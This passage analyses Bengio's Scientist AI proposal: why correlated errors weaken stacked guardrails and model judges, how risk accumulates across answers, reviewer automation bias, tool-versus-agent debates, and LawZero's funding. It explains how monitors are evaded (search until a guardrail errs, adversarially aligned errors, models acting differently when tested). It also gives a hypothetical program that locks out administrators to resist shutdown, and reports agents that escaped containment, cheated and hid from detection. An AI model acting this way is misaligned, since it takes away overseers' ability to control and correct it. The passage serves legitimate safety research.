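Formal checks can also cover part of an answer. For the cracked bridge, a program could verify the calculation of how much weight the girder can carry with a crack of a given length, but an inspector would still have to measure the crack.

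## How much protection several checks add

Several imperfect checks can protect people better than one good check, but only if they miss different answers. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad answers, and any one of them can block a release. If their misses are independent, the chance that a bad answer gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Of 1,000 bad answers, one gets through. Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 fall in a blind spot common to all three checks. They might recommend a drug combination whose danger appears nowhere in the records that the checks learned from. Each check still misses 100 answers, but 50 of these are the same for all three. Outside the blind spot, each check misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%, so the joint miss rate is

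0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 50 bad answers now get through, fifty times as many as before. A fourth check with the same blind spot would stop almost none of them.

To find the problem, the operators have to run all three checks on the same bad answers and count those that every check misses. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal it, because each misses 10% in both cases. The combined test works only if it includes answers from the blind spot, and the people who write the test may not know about the blind spot.

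Extra checks also block more good answers. If each check independently blocks 5% of good answers, the three together block about 14%. Blocking an answer only when at least two checks flag it would cut this to 0.7%, but independent checks would then miss 2.8% of bad answers instead of 0.1%. No voting rule catches a bad answer that no check flags.

### When a Predictor guards another Predictor

Checks tend to miss the same problems when they have a common origin. Two copies with the same weights make the same mistake on the same question. Networks trained separately on the same records can all miss a hazard that the records omit. A prior that makes some mechanism very unlikely affects every system that starts from it. Even unrelated checks can fail together if they all rely on the same false report.

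In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second instance of the Scientist AI could guard the first, adding redundancy when the stakes are high. They want this Guardrail to be conservative by considering every plausible reading of a safety rule, rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely, and passing difficult cases to people. Another argument for using a copy is that it is exactly as capable as the system it checks, while a weaker checker might not understand the answer.

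A second copy of the model adds some protection because it answers a different question. The first copy estimates how likely a bridge is to close, and the second estimates what will happen if engineers read that figure. The second can therefore stop a correct forecast that would be dangerous to publish. It protects much less against a false belief that affects both estimates.

The cracked bridge from the previous section shows why. The correct probability that the crack is growing is 40%, but suppose that the Predictor puts it at 5% and so gives a reassuring forecast. If the crack isn't growing, the chance of an accident is 0.5%. If it is growing, the chance is 1% as long as the engineers keep inspecting the bridge, and 4% if the forecast persuades them to stop. A Guardrail with the same false belief calculates as follows:

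- Forecast withheld: 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.525%
- Forecast released: 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.675%

The log-odds of an accident rise by 0.25, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the Guardrail releases the forecast. A checker that gave the growing crack a 40% probability would estimate that the accident risk rises from 0.7% to 1.9%. That is an increase of 1.0 in log-odds, which is above the threshold, so this checker would block the forecast.

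A threshold of 0.2 would have caught this mistake, but it would also have blocked more harmless answers. And if both instances had put the chance of a growing crack at 1%, the estimated rise would have been only 0.06. A conservative threshold can make up for moderate errors in an estimate, but not for a hazard that the estimate leaves out almost entirely.

Training the Guardrail separately would help with errors that arise by chance in one training run, but both Predictors would still be trained to approximate the same Bayesian posterior. If the records contain no sign that such cracks grow in cold weather, better training brings both closer to the same wrong answer. To avoid this, a developer has to change the data, the prior or the method. Splitting the records between the two Predictors would make their errors more different, but each would have less to learn from. An inspector who measures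 the crack provides a check that doesn't depend on the records.

The bound in the 2026 safety argument applies to the answering Predictor and its Guardrail as one system, so the argument does not rely on one instance catching another's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues state the guarantee for one Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

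The available measurements come from ordinary language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the paper compares 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

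A model that judges answers by its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose that the answering model and the judge are both wrong on the same 15% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9% of all questions, compared with 5% if they agreed only by chance. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects correct answers that it believes are wrong. These findings support using a capable checker.

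*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, adjusting for agreement by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. After this adjustment, the more accurate models' mistakes were still more alike. A checker strong enough to understand an oracle's answers may therefore also be more likely to share its errors.

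Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

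These studies compare pairs of models. To find out what a whole panel is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

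effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The panel of k = 9 models had an average correlation of φ = 0.391, which gave it 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

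Using models from different companies hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, had the most similar errors of any pair. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority views. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Newer models have since surpassed the nine that Kohli tested, and their errors may be either more or less similar to one another.

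The number of effective votes is also a poor guide to how many bad answers will get past every check. For the three checks with a 5% blind spot, the correlation between misses is about 0.47, which gives 1.5 effective votes. Independent checks numbering 1.5 would miss about 3% of bad answers, but these three together miss 5%. Operators who want to know the joint miss rate have to measure it.

Some systems save effort by adding a different kind of check only when the models disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that calls in a logic solver, a program that applies fixed rules, when five models split three to two. The solver is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the models, but it isn't used when they all agree on a wrong answer. Such errors are not rare. Kohli's nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. If their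 errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%.

Another remedy is to give less weight to checks that tend to fail together. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared errors among 18 models from six families, beyond those expected when a question is hard or a wrong option is tempting. Judges more readily accepted wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers then reduced the weight of any checker whose errors resembled those of the other checkers or of the model under review. This weighting was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. It would reduce the weight of a copy of the oracle especially sharply, because the copy's errors match the oracle's exactly.

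Reweighting can't recover information that no checker has. The methods that worked reliably in Kohli's tests closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

A simulation in *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) isolates the effect of dependence by holding each check's error rate at 35%. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on good and on bad answers, and a single check scored 66%. A majority of five scored as follows:

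| How the errors are related | Gain over a single check, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11.0 |
| Clustered on certain items | 8.2 |
| Common cause in the prompt | 5.1 |
| Drifting together over time | 2.3 |
| Aligned by an adversary | −1.3 |

In the last case, five checks were worse than one. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, so operators can't assume that errors will always be accidental. If any one check can block an answer, adding another can't let more bad answers through, but it can still give operators false confidence.

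### Small risks that pass every check

Even perfect checks can approve a series of answers that is dangerous as a whole. In the earlier example, a hundred answers that each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm raised the risk from 0.1% to about 96%, though no single answer reached the threshold of 0.5. A second or third Guardrail would approve them too, because the estimate for each answer is correct.

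The risk is only 0.3% after ten answers and 2% after thirty, but it reaches 13% after fifty and 52% after seventy. Most of the answers may already be public by the time anyone notices the danger.

The total harm from several answers can differ from the sum of the harms estimated for each one. A hundred answers that repeat the same fact may do little more harm than the first. Two short answers that combine into a lethal drug instruction do more harm together than their separate estimates suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, designers therefore have to check or assume the safety of a whole run separately for each kind of harm and each way of using the system, even if the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior exactly.

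The two risk budgets that the paper suggests, equal allowances and a running account, work only if the designers know how the risks of individual answers combine and limit the length of the run. Bengio and colleagues leave other options to future work, including resets after each episode and thresholds that change over time. Suppose that the total is 0.5 in log-odds, which would let a risk of 0.1% rise to about 0.16%:

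- Equal allowances over 100 answers would block every answer that adds 0.1, even though the total has room for five of them.
- A running account would release those five and then block anything that adds risk. Harmless answers cost nothing, but trivial questions could use up the budget before a doctor asks an urgent one, and a hostile user could exhaust it on purpose.
- A daily reset avoids this shortage. But if the risk carries over from one day to the next, twenty days at 0.5 would again lift a risk of 0.1% to about 96%, so a reset is suitable only for harms that end with the episode.
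- A threshold that halves each time, from 0.25 to 0.125 and so on, keeps the total below 0.5 however many answers there are. By the tenth answer, however, the allowance is below 0.0005, which is probably too small for the Predictor to estimate reliably.

All of these budgets depend on the Predictor's own estimates, so shared errors matter here too. If each estimate is typically off by 0.02 and the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error over 100 answers is about 0.2. If every estimate is 0.02 too low for the same reason, the total error is 2. The run would then add 2.5 to the log-odds while appearing to stay within its budget of 0.5, and the risk would reach 1.2%.

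### People as reviewers

People learn about the world differently from language models, so they might catch mistakes that the models share. Kohli's data offer some support for this. A panel of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But this estimate assumes that the reviewers are interchangeable and judge each item separately. Colleagues who trained with the same handbook would probably share more errors. The estimate also compares people only with one another, and Kohli leaves open whether a mixed panel of people and models would do better than models alone.

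If a service gives a million answers a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If the Guardrail refers only one answer in a thousand, four or five people can do the work. But they then see only the answers the Guardrail flags, so they can't catch the problems it misses.

The operators could also have people review a random sample of approved answers. This can uncover common faults but is unlikely to find rare ones. If one approved answer in 100,000 is dangerous, a daily sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any.

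A reviewer who sees a dangerous answer may let it through because the machine has approved it. Psychologists call this overreliance on automated advice "automation bias." Suppose the Guardrail misses 10% of bad answers, and a careful reviewer misses 20% of the bad answers it lets through. Together they miss 2%. If the machine's approval makes the reviewer careless, so that 70% of the remaining bad answers get through, they miss 7%, and the reviewer still helps but much less than the operators expect.

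Agreement among several models could make this worse. A reviewer who hears that nine models all approved an answer may see little reason to examine it, yet about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test was wrong. Goel and colleagues expect people to rely more on AI checks as models improve, because the remaining mistakes will be harder for people to find.

Operators can reduce over-reliance by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. They can also plant known bad answers among the approved ones to measure how many the reviewers miss. Neither method helps much if the reviewers can't understand the answer.

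Reviewers also read the answers, and may be the first people a persuasive answer influences, so the counterfactual oracle's rules about shutdown and erased answers apply to them too. With any oracle, someone who reviews a forecast of a bank failure can move their own savings or warn relatives before deciding whether to block the forecast.

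## When people or programs act on the answers

An answer that passes every check can still do harm, depending on who or what acts on it. Even a short program that acts on the answers can turn an oracle that only estimates probabilities into part of an agent.

Suppose a retailer writes a program to keep its website online for the next month. The program has a password for the company's servers and repeats five steps:

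1. It lists some possible actions.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve the goal.
3. It chooses the action with the highest probability.
4. It carries out that action.
5. It adds the result to the context for its next questions and starts again.

If G is the goal and cₜ is the context in round t, the program chooses

aₜ = the action a with the highest Q(G | cₜ, do(a))

In the first round, the Predictor gives a 90% chance of success for updating the server software, 93% for renting a backup server, and 97% for removing the administrators' ability to switch the site off. All three estimates are correct, and the third is the highest because administrators sometimes take the site down by mistake. The program therefore locks the administrators out.

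The preference for staying online comes from step 3, a single line of ordinary code, and not from the Predictor. A program meant to take the site offline would get the same three numbers from the Predictor and choose the lowest. Resisting shutdown is a standard example of an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other aim. Here it appears even though no network has learned to pursue anything.

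Each step of the loop leaves some safeguards in place and gets round others:

| Step | What still protects people | What no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Listing actions | People can inspect the list | The Predictor's training, which has no bearing on what the program proposes |
| Asking for probabilities | Honest training, so the estimates favour no outcome | Questions about an unread answer, because the program needs to know what its action will do |
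| Choosing the highest | People can read the rule in the code | The ban on rewarding effects, which covers training but not the program's choices |
| Acting | The Guardrail, if the program has to consult it | The limit to reporting probabilities, because the program can do whatever its password allows |
| Feeding back the result | The Predictor still stores nothing itself | The benefit of statelessness, because the context records the plan's progress |

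The Guardrail normally judges the harm of releasing an answer. A figure of 97% is harmless on a manager's screen but not when this program receives it. The Guardrail can therefore estimate the harm correctly only if the context describes the program. It is safer to make the program submit each action for approval before step 4.

Even then, a program that searches through many actions can come across the Guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the program tries 1,000 harmful variations, the chance that at least one gets through is

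1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 variations, the chance is over 99%. The program only has to try the next action on its list whenever the Guardrail blocks one; it doesn't have to be looking for mistakes.

A manager who asks the system every morning what would raise sales most, and always does it, is following the same procedure as a program that acts on each answer automatically. But the manager can refuse a step that looks wrong, and each round takes a day instead of a second.

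The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a user could build an agent around the Scientist AI in this way. The guarantees in the 2026 safety argument do not cover this problem or deliberate misuse by people. Bengio and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

### Tools and agents

People were arguing about whether advice is a safe alternative to action long before the Scientist AI. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise.

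Another post, *Tools versus agents*, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of tool and agent AI. Both calculate which action would maximise a parameter P, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky agreed that agents could be dangerous but, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, thought developers didn't need to build them. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle that has its own goals and must be kept in a box.

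In the post's example, a tool asked to prevent human suffering might return two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. As long as the summary makes clear which plan is which, a person would reject the first and could carry out the second.

Yudkowsky's reply, also from 2012, focused on that summary. Travel time is a simple measure of a good route, and a driver can easily understand the result. A plan to reorganise an economy has countless consequences, and a summary can mention only a few. To choose the ones readers would want to know about, the tool needs a good model of what people care about, which is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky did not dismiss such tools, but he denied that they were an obvious solution.

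The Scientist AI partly answers this objection. Its Guardrail checks for a harm that people have named in ordinary language, so the Predictor doesn't have to decide which consequences matter. But someone still has to think of the harm beforehand, and the retailer might not have thought of the administrators.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. One reason is economic. If a program makes 1,000 decisions and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one, approval takes more than eight hours, so a company that skips it has an advantage. The other is that agents should become more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which data to study, how long to work on a question, and when to look something up or run an experiment. A tool that waits for people to make these choices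 will learn more slowly.

By 2012, share trading had already moved from using computers as tools to using them as agents. They first evaluated financial models for human traders, then took over the traders' bookkeeping, and eventually executed whole strategies.

By late 2026, AI agents were in wide use, and some had caused serious incidents. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that in July a swarm of agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

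These events support Branwen's economic argument, since companies did build agents. They also support Karnofsky's view that agents are dangerous. They provide less evidence about whether agents are inherently more intelligent, because no company has spent comparable sums on a system that only answers questions. Now that companies build agents, many of an oracle's users may be programs, and a safeguard that depends on a sensible person reading each answer would then protect much less.

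### Guarding other companies' agents

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the plan "fails to think through the consequences of success". Suppose someone asks a working Scientist AI how to cure cancer. The correct answer might include building an agent to work on cancer. The answer would be honest, but a reader who followed it would build the kind of system that the Scientist AI was meant to replace.

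In the short term, Bengio proposes using the Predictor as a Guardrail that checks each action proposed by AI agents, including other companies' agents. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, pointed out that predicting harm requires understanding consequences but does not require having goals. He compared the arrangement to a prison, where the guard who holds the keys must not be deceptive, even if the prisoner is.

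In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that companies currently use two kinds of monitor. Some are small networks trained to recognise particular harms, which a more capable agent could outwit. Others are full-scale language models, which may be deceptive themselves. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, understood that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor itself because weaker models did the job less well. Wiblin thought that even a less intelligent Scientist AI could be useful as an independent judge, and Bengio agreed.

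The Predictor is also meant to report a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain its estimate is. Suppose the limit on risk is 1%, and the Guardrail estimates a risk of 0.1% but gives a range from 0.01% to 5%. A cautious Guardrail would block the action because the top of the range exceeds the limit. This helps with unfamiliar questions if the network detects that they are unfamiliar.

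Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no Guardrail is perfect and an agent trained against one could find harmful actions that it fails to reject. The agent could find them more easily with records of which actions the Guardrail had rejected before. Bengio therefore regards the Guardrail as a way to reduce risk while researchers develop something better.

### An agent built from the Predictor

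Critics had objected that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent. When Wiblin raised this objection, Bengio replied that he had focused too much on non-agentic predictors when explaining the idea, and that in the longer term he now intends to convert the oracle into an agent himself, deliberately and with safety built in.

The retailer's program asked only about its goal. Bengio's agent would ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal is S, it would look for an action with a high value of

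Q(G and S | c, do(a))

Let S be the condition that the administrators can still switch the website off. Renting a backup server doesn't affect their control, so it stays at 93%. Locking the administrators out drops from 97% to almost zero, so the program now rents the server.

The agent also needs a separate limit on harm, because an action can have a high combined probability and still be dangerous. Suppose another action has a 99% chance of keeping the site online and, independently, a 5% chance of taking control away from the administrators. Its combined probability is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, which is higher than the harmless backup server's. The agent would therefore accept a serious risk for a small gain in reliability.

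The Guardrail also needs protection against overtraining of the policy, which is the part of an agent that selects actions. If developers train the policy separately to get the highest score, it may learn to propose actions that the Guardrail misjudges. Bengio wants one network to serve as both policy and Guardrail. Developers would train both functions together and stop the policy from optimising strongly where the Guardrail is uncertain.

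This removes one incentive to look for the Guardrail's mistakes, but the two functions would then share blind spots, as a Predictor and a Guardrail with the same weights do.

Bengio said that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety argument can be extended to the agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't do so. He called the agent the most ambitious part of the programme and expected it might take years.

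### Whether anyone can build it and whether it can compete

It is hard to say what training would produce a system that answers questions truthfully. If people reward answers they like, a network may learn to give pleasing answers rather than true ones. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that researchers have tried for decades to construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The post argues that training on human text instead would again produce a model that can play a malicious character.

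Bengio's design avoids a formal language by stating its hypotheses in ordinary sentences. It uses human text but labels most of it as what somebody said. In the interview, he said engineers would choose the label for a whole source, such as a database of measurements, so nobody would have to judge every statement. He expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference. The network uses the verified facts mainly to learn how to phrase a claim about the world. Computer programs can supply these facts easily, because anyone can run a program and record its output.

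This answers the objection about formal languages. It answers the general worry about truth less well, because it still has to work in subjects such as politics, where there are few verified facts.

The same forum post says that a system that can't act will always lag behind rivals that explore, and that nobody can deduce causes without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The poster answered that a system relying on these would only index human knowledge.

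The objection goes too far if it means that the learner must perform every action itself. A randomised drug trial shows what the drug causes, whoever runs it, and a Predictor can learn from the published results. Bengio said that training could also use records of what other agents did and what happened next. But if nobody has run the relevant experiment, the Predictor may have to remain uncertain while a rival runs it and learns the result.

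A good predictor can at least suggest which experiment to run. Scientists measure an experiment's value by its information gain, which is how much the result would reduce their uncertainty on average. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The probability of a positive blood test is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, while the probability of a positive scan is 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The blood test has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, compared with only 0.007 for the scan.

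Bengio would add a Guardrail to reject experiments that might hurt people. But someone or something still has to carry out the chosen experiment, and he accepts that a system that did so automatically would be an agent. His answer to the objection that oracles learn too slowly therefore depends partly on an agent he has not yet built.

Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training does now, because it can use the same kinds of network, most of the same data and the same efficiency improvements. Only the objective and the way the data is prepared change. Wiblin estimated that a company using an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would need about twice the computing power, since it would have to train two models. Bengio called this roughly right but thought that a Guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in harm. A competitive agent would need as much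 computing power as the leading models.

Running the system could also take more computation. To choose among 20 actions, a simple version of the loop needs 20 estimates of success, 20 of harm, and one of the harm from doing nothing. That is 41 queries for one step, whereas an ordinary agent can output its next action directly. A trained policy would need fewer queries because it could propose a few good actions at once.

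Bengio thinks the Scientist AI could be more capable than its rivals because it has to break its reasoning into explicit statements and look for causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in the method if it promised better models. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Neither can settle the question without trials of the full method.

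The Scientist AI may not have to match its rivals everywhere, because banks and armed forces might accept a less capable system if it were more reliable. Bengio expects them to be the first users. He also argues that a safe and competent system would make regulation easier, because governments could demand proof of safety without fearing that their own companies would fall behind.

### Honest answers for people who mean harm

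Branwen notes that people can misuse an oracle even if it stays contained and is itself safe. Someone who wants to keep voters at home could ask how well each of ten false rumours would work, then spread the most effective one. The oracle's honesty may make this easier, because accurate estimates would be more useful to that person than frequent lies.

The Guardrail should block such questions, but it is part of the ordinary code around the Predictor. In his 2025 talk, Bengio warned that anyone who can download a model's weights can delete the lines of code that contain its safety conditions. Deleting the Scientist AI's Guardrail would leave an honest Predictor that answers every question. A company can prevent this by keeping the weights on its own servers, but then only the company has access to the unguarded version.

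Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his guarantee covers harm an AI does "of its own accord", not harm people use it to do. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the Guardrail and tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control.

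Bengio's proposed remedy is a coalition of countries that agree to develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. Wiblin objected that the coalition could oppress everyone else, or that one member could seize control of it. Bengio suggested starting with democracies, writing clear commitments into the treaty, and spreading power widely enough that one bad government could not take over. He presented this as something to work towards, without assurance that it would succeed.

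### LawZero by December 2026

LawZero has made more progress in raising money and publishing theory than in building the system. It launched in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. Around the same time, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

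Governments then became its largest backers. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million (about US$216 million).

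BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. LawZero is setting up the facilities with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

Its main publication is the formal safety argument of July 2026. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the argument as support for an AI that would watch, judge and block the models companies already run. Before the demonstrations planned for 2027, Bengio wanted to release the software that labels the training data and adapt an existing open-weight model into a first Guardrail.

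Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. LawZero can't pay for that itself, so it needs results strong enough to persuade companies, governments or donors to do so. He worried that the leading companies might be too busy competing to look at the results.
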